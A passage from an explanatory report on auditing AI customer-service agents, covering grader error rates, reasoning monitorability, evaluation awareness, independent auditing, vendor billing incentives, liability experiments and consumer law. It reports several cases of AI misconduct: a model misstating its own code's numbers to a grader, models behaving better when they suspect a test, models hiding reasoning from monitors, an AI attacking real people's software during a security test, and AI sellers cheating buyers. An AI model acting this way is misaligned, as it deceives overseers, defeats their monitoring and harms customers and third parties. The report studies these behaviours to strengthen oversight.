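A persuasive agent may also mislead both AI graders and human reviewers. Su and colleagues cite research in which manipulative framing led AI judges to reward incorrect answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes checking programming work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanation was so convincing that peralice at first suspected the grader was faulty, but closer checking showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code. When a grader and an agent disagree, the reviewer should check the records before reading the agent's explanation.

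Even a good grader produces many false alarms when the offence is rare. Suppose it reads 100,000 conversations, of which 500 are misleading. It catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

| | Misleading | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 4,975 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 94,525 |

Only one flag in 12 is correct, so an operator that penalized or retrained its agent after every flag would mostly be penalizing or retraining it for honest replies. The grader is still very useful for choosing which conversations people review. Reviewers who read the 5,425 flagged conversations would find 450 misleading ones, compared with about 27 in the same number chosen at random.

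The 50 misses are harder to study because they make up only about one in 1,900 of the unflagged conversations. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of those will probably find none. It takes less work to plant conversations that staff know to be misleading and count how many the grader flags. Staff should write new ones regularly and include subtle omissions as well as blatant lies. If the vendor has trained the agent against this grader, the agent's remaining false statements are likely to be the kinds the grader misses, and testing with older kinds will make the grader look better than it is.

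### What the agent's reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and this text can help an auditor tell a lie from a mistake. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is now typical to have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing both its actions and its reasoning. AISI also found that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

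A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), explains two of the changes. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and they are better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to. The institute did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

The damage is limited in customer service, because an agent has to send customers a message to deceive them. An auditor can find a false promise by comparing the message with the records, without reading the agent's reasoning. The reasoning matters more for finding out why the agent made the promise and for detecting misconduct the customer never sees, such as an altered contact detail. Innocent-looking reasoning does not prove that a false statement was an honest error.

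### Agents that recognise a test

Mystery shopping only works if the person being tested believes the tester is a customer. AI agents may recognize that they are being tested, and this evaluation awareness is now common in leading models. Developers report on it in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that read some of the model's internal states, and a judge decided whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It had done so in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema's complaint is that the card gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that, nobody can correct the other test results for it.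 Anthropic does ask its models to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is observing them.

peralice measured the effect directly in one case. Claude Fable 5.2 worked in a test environment that contained a tempting shortcut, and took it in 34% of attempts. With one added sentence, which told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly reacted, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it involved a technical task and no customers. Still, Fable 5.2's response looks much like that of the sellers who behaved well while an assessor sat in the room.

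An AI agent can't see its assessor as a salesperson can, so it can recognise a test only from the conversation, and simulated customers may give it plenty of clues. Su and colleagues found that when GPT-4o played the customer, it slipped into the salesperson's role in 17% of cases. A model they trained to play the customer still did so in almost 9%. Chen found that simulated customers also resist too little. A test in which the customer rarely refuses will rarely show how the agent responds to a refusal, which is when pressure selling is most likely.

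Human testers avoid most of these faults, and they do not need to be professionals. Innovations for Poverty Action describes volunteers in Bangladesh and Uganda who learned to do mystery shopping with the help of an app. An operator could give testers like these real products to ask about and let them type in their own words. Operators that want to run as many tests as simulated testers allow can at least start the simulated conversations with real customers' messages.

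### Whether live checks solve the problem

A random sample of live conversations, picked after they have ended, gives a fairer picture than any staged test because there is no tester for the agent to recognise. The agent may still suspect a test, but its suspicion affects reviewed and unreviewed conversations equally. Recording every call has the same advantage with human staff, since a seller who knows about the recording has no unrecorded calls in which to behave differently.

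Staged tests can be badly misleading when agents suspect them more often than they suspect real conversations. Imagine an agent that misleads 1% of customers when it suspects a test and 5% when it does not:

| | Share of conversations in which the agent suspects a test | Share in which it misleads the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Staged tests | 90% | 1.4% |
| Live conversations | 10% | 4.6% |

An operator with a limit of 2% would approve this agent before launch and later find that its rate was more than twice the limit. The gap equals the difference in suspicion (80 percentage points) times the difference in behaviour (4 points), so it disappears if the agent cannot tell tests from customers or behaves the same with both.

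Operators can estimate the gap for their own agent by comparing staged and live conversations about the same kind of request. If the agent misleads real customers more often, it may have suspected that the staged conversations were tests, though the testers may also have asked easier questions. The agent's instructions have to be identical in both settings, because peralice's result suggests that one stray sentence about testing in the staged version could spoil the comparison.

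Adding that sentence to the live instructions too, so that the agent always believes someone is testing it, would be unreliable. The effect appeared in one environment and was almost absent in the previous version of the model. The belief could also make an agent careless.

Something like this has already happened outside customer service. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

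Live checks also find problems only after the customers in the sample have been affected, and they include few rare events. An agent may not face questions about a product recall until the day thousands of people ask about one. Operators therefore need staged tests before launch and for unusual cases, even though an agent may recognise them as tests. Bad behaviour in a staged test is stronger evidence than good behaviour, which may only mean that the agent recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If an agent lies to a mystery shopper, the operator should not excuse the lie even if the agent had guessed who was asking.

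## Who audits the agent and who is liable

An audit is worth little if the auditor gains from a clean result. In some of the British incentive schemes that the FCA described in 2014, line managers checked the quality of their team's sales while earning bonuses from those sales. Suppose a manager earns £20 for each policy her team sells, and she finds one that the customer didn't need. If she reports it, she loses £20 and has to argue with a colleague. Nearly all the firms with such schemes had looked for conflicts of interest, but some that found one lacked the data or extra testing to deal with it.

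An outside auditor still has a conflict of interest if the firm under audit chooses and pays them. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised experiment on factories.

### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that might pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the work cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind.

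Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants over two years and changed four things for a random half of them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report said.
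- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges took measurements at plants in both groups so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions.

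Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to be just under the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading. Some 73% of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

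The next table covers all the pollutants and combines several of the study's estimates.

| Who chose the auditor | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| The researchers | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the assigned auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit when only 14% were.

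Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they still found that it reported more truthfully about the plants that had not hired it. Choosing more honest auditors would therefore have left most of the problem unsolved.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or power of about one plant in ten. Accurate audits would probably not have had this effect if nobody acted on them.

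The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Re-checks alone would be weak if lenient auditors still got more work, and random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the auditors' honesty, since they estimate that proper work cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more, while the fee rose by only 21,000.

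### When the vendor counts its own successes

A company that buys an AI agent can know less than Gujarat's regulator did, because the vendor may define a resolution, count the resolutions, charge for each one and supply the tool that grades the agent's replies.

When a vendor charges per resolution, its revenue depends on the definition of a resolution. In 2023 the software company Intercom began charging $0.99 per resolution for its agent Fin. Its terms counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help. Brinsa (2026) objects in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* that such counts include customers who give up after the third irrelevant answer.

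Let *s* be the share of contacts the agent really settles, and *q* the share of the remaining customers who leave without reaching a person. At $1 per counted resolution, the vendor earns this much from 100 contacts:

100 × [*s* + *q*(1 − *s*)]

| Really settled, *s* | Unhelped customers who leave, *q* | Vendor's fee |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | $60 |
| 80% | 0% | $80 |
| 60% | 50% | $80 |
| 70% | 50% | $85 |

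A vendor earning $60 can reach $80 by solving half of the cases its agent now fails, or by making a human so hard to reach that half of those customers give up. The second is likely to be cheaper. When customers give up, the vendor also earns less from real improvement. If *q* is 50%, raising the true rate from 60% to 70% brings in only $5, because the vendor would have been paid for half of the newly satisfied customers anyway.

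The distortion is largest for the tasks the agent handles worst. Brinsa cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Chatbots have improved a lot since then. At the 17% rate, if half of the unhelped customers left, a vendor would bill for about 58 of every 100 disputes, including about 41 that were unsolved.

Payment per resolution still has advantages over the alternatives, because a vendor paid per conversation earns as much from a failure as from a success, and one paid per message has a reason to make chats longer. The problem is treating a customer's silence as success. When a customer leaves a chat without confirming that the problem is solved, the operator can refuse to pay unless its own records show that the refund went out or the card was reissued. It can also take back the fee if the customer returns with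 the same problem.

The Gujarat reform translates fairly directly, because vendors and reviewers have money at stake, as did the people and firms it acted on. An AI grader has no fee to lose, but somebody chose it, wrote its instructions and set the passing score. An operator could have reviewers appointed by a department that did not buy the agent. That department could pay them a fixed fee, re-check a sample of their verdicts against payment records, and pay more to those whose verdicts prove accurate. The operator could also choose at random among several graders built on different models, so that the vendor cannot train its agent to satisfy one of them.

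How independent the reviewer needs to be depends on who will rely on the findings. An operator that hires a reviewer to check its vendor mostly wants the truth, since it is paying for every false resolution, although the manager who chose the vendor may want it less. If a regulator or the public also relies on the review, the operator, like the polluting plant, has a reason to look for a lenient reviewer, so somebody else should appoint one.

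### What liability changed among AI sellers

An audit can expose a false claim, but someone must still be liable for the harm. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested a strict form of liability in a simulated market where sellers know more than buyers, as a mechanic knows more than a driver. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, played every role.

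Four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the sellers could tell which. A small repair cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while a big repair cost 6 and fixed either. A repair that worked was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market kept 1.6. Sellers posted a price for each repair. They could cheat by doing a small repair on a big problem, doing a big repair on a small one, or charging for the big repair after doing the small one.

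The researchers gave the sellers either no objective or one of three: to maximise the seller's own payoff, to care only about fairness between seller and buyer, or to maximise the two parties' total payoff.

In one-round markets with no special rule, sellers given no objective and sellers told to maximise their own payoff always planned to do the small repair and charge for the big one. The fairness and total-payoff objectives removed most of the cheating. But buyers avoided every type of seller except those maximising the total payoff, who priced so low that they lost money.

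When sellers were liable, they had to fix the buyer's problem, and every buyer entered the market whatever the sellers' objective. The rule did not limit prices, though, and sellers with a selfish objective or none still overcharged whenever they could. They posted a price of about 8 for either repair, so a buyer with a small problem paid about 8 for work that cost 2. At that price, buyers still gained 2 and sellers 4 on average, so both were better off than if the buyer had stayed out of the market.

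Liability in this experiment was unusually reliable because the program removed the option of leaving a big problem unsolved, whereas a court can only order compensation after a customer has noticed the harm, complained and won. The result is therefore better evidence for hard limits in software, such as a payment system that blocks payments above a cap, than for lawsuits. Sellers in the liability markets also read in their instructions that they were legally obliged to solve the problem, while sellers in the other markets read that they were *not* obliged to, which comes close to permission to leave it unsolved.

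Other remedies worked less well on AI sellers than on human sellers. In longer markets of 16 rounds, Erlei and Meub compared the AI sellers with human sellers from an earlier laboratory experiment. The table shows how often sellers did the small repair on a big problem. The middle column covers markets where buyers could recognise a seller who had cheated them before, and the last column covers markets where sellers could charge only for the repair they had done.

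| Seller | No rule | Recognisable sellers | Charge must match repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% |
| AI, no objective | almost 100% | 87% | 100% |
| AI, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| AI, fairness | 2% | 5% | under 1% |
| AI, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% |

Human sellers cheated less when buyers could identify them or see what they had done. The AI sellers' behaviour depended far more on their objective than on either of these. Reputation had so little effect partly because the AI buyers chose mainly by price and kept going back to sellers who had cheated them, which human customers might not do.

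Under the rule about charges, sellers told to be fair earned about 0.9 to 1.2 per round, slightly more than selfish sellers and those with no objective. An operator may be able to use an honest agent without losing income where customers can see what they are paying for.

Operators should not be too alarmed that cheating was almost universal among sellers given no objective. In the refund experiment, most models with no business aim told customers the truth. The instructions in the seller study described a game between Player A and Player B, listed the payoffs, and told the model to find a strategy and stay in character, so a model could reasonably take the payoffs as its aim. The study also used only one model, now about a year old.

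### Rules already in force

In British financial regulation, an appointed representative is a business that sells under the authorisation of another firm, called the principal. According to the FCA, the principal remains responsible for managing the risk of mis-selling when the representative has its own sales staff, so it has to understand how those staff are paid. In 2013, 16% of the incentive schemes in the FCA's online assessment involved representatives with their own sales staff. Some principals had only partial information about those staff's incentives, or none.

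An operator that doesn't know whether its vendor trained the agent on sales is as badly informed as those principals were, although supplying software does not by itself make a vendor an appointed representative. Outside finance, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading commercial practices however a business carries them out. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

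The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. When Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death, the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the website said the opposite, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

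The decision does not bind other courts, and nothing in it suggests that a sales target caused the error, but it rejects the most convenient defence an operator could offer. Moffatt had a screenshot of what the chatbot told him, but a customer who heard the same promise from a voice agent would usually have to rely on the operator's own recording.

In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading statements by any trader, whether or not the trader uses AI. The newer AI Act requires vendors to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Since June 2026, a directive on financial services sold at a distance has given customers whose seller uses tools such as chatbots a right to human intervention before they sign a contract.

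The United States has no federal statute about AI in customer service, but the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in general. Some states go further. Utah's artificial intelligence law, which took effect in May 2024, prevents a company from defending itself against a consumer protection claim by saying that generative AI made the statement at issue.

### Rules on the way

California has passed its 15-minute rule on reaching a person, which takes effect in January 2027. The rule requires only a good-faith effort, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) adds that businesses must book the callback within one business day and may not present their chatbots as human. The law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so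 mid-sized businesses are exempt.

New York City published its proposed rules on 20 October 2026 and set a public hearing for 19 November. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the start date depends on how many comments the city receives, and that a transition period would follow. The rules would apply to any company doing business in the city, and would cover phone menus as well as AI agents. Companies would have to tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system. Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that.

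According to Brinsa's account of the draft, the city would presume that a business breaks the rule if its automated system offers no way to reach a person, though the business could try to prove otherwise. At least once a year, businesses would also have to count the automated interactions resolved without a transfer to a human, and those in which the customer had returned within 72 hours of an earlier attempt. The repeat count is a useful check on the resolution count. But each business would produce its own figures, and the Gujarat audits show that reports can cluster just inside a limit when nobody re-checks them.

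Under the draft, relying on a technology would also be no defence against a violation of any rule the city's consumer agency enforces, so an operator could not escape liability by blaming its vendor's model. The operator might recover its losses from the vendor, but only if their contract allows it. Otherwise, the operator pays the customer for the false promise, even though a vendor paid per resolution has already collected its dollar for that conversation.

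### How large a penalty has to be

Compensation alone does little to discourage false statements. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses a $100 refund, and one customer in 20 pursues the matter and wins. The operator saves $100 on each refusal and pays back $5 on average. To remove the gain, the amount payable has to reach

gain ÷ chance that a customer claims successfully

which is $2,000 in this case. Under New York's proposal, violators would owe restitution as well as a fine. If the city treated each wronged customer as a separate violation, a repeat offender would pay $3,600 for each one it was caught refusing. Wrongful refusals would then stop paying once the city caught about 3% of them. For a first violation, at $625, it would have to catch 16%.

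Few operators set out to lie, but the same sum affects how much they will spend to prevent their agents from lying. The threat should apply to the operator and the vendor, who can redesign the agent, and be kept out of the agent's instructions, where it could backfire.

### Whether liability makes agents less useful

Heavier liability could also make service worse for customers. If an operator pays for false statements but not for useless ones, it has a reason to deploy an agent that says as little as possible. Suppose an agent explains refund rights clearly but is wrong once in 100 conversations, and each error costs the operator $200. Clear answers then cost $2 per conversation in expected claims, while a reply that only links to the terms and conditions costs nothing. If a conversation with staff costs $3.40, as in Tannenbaum's trial, the operator recovers the cost of clear answers only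 if they prevent a staff conversation at least 59% of the time.

An operator might instead withdraw the agent. Customers would lose quick answers at night, and small firms that cannot afford a large claim would probably withdraw theirs first.

In Erlei and Meub's experiment, liability brought buyers into the market, which suggests that people may use a service more when it has to deliver. But sellers could not turn away a buyer who had chosen them or give a vague answer, so the experiment could not show whether liability would lead them to do either.

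Lawmakers can reduce the problem by penalizing evasion too. Under New York's draft, a business that promises customer service would commit a deceptive practice if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that do not address their problem, or gave them unresponsive or irrelevant information. A business whose agent answered every question with a link would risk violating this rule. California's duty to connect customers with a person also discourages evasion.

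An operator could meet either set of rules by hiring a few people with no authority to fix anything. Customers who reach them may gain nothing, since, as Brinsa points out, a representative who cannot reverse a charge is just another dead end. New York would also let a business offer one of seven alternatives, including a contact form or an email address, when no staff are free or the queue is unreasonably long.

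Withdrawing an agent from part of its work can be the right response to liability. If the agent handles returns well but billing disputes badly, the operator can keep it for returns and send disputes straight to staff who can issue refunds. A vendor paid per resolution has a reason to resist this, because it would lose its fees on those disputes, including the ones in which the customer would have given up.
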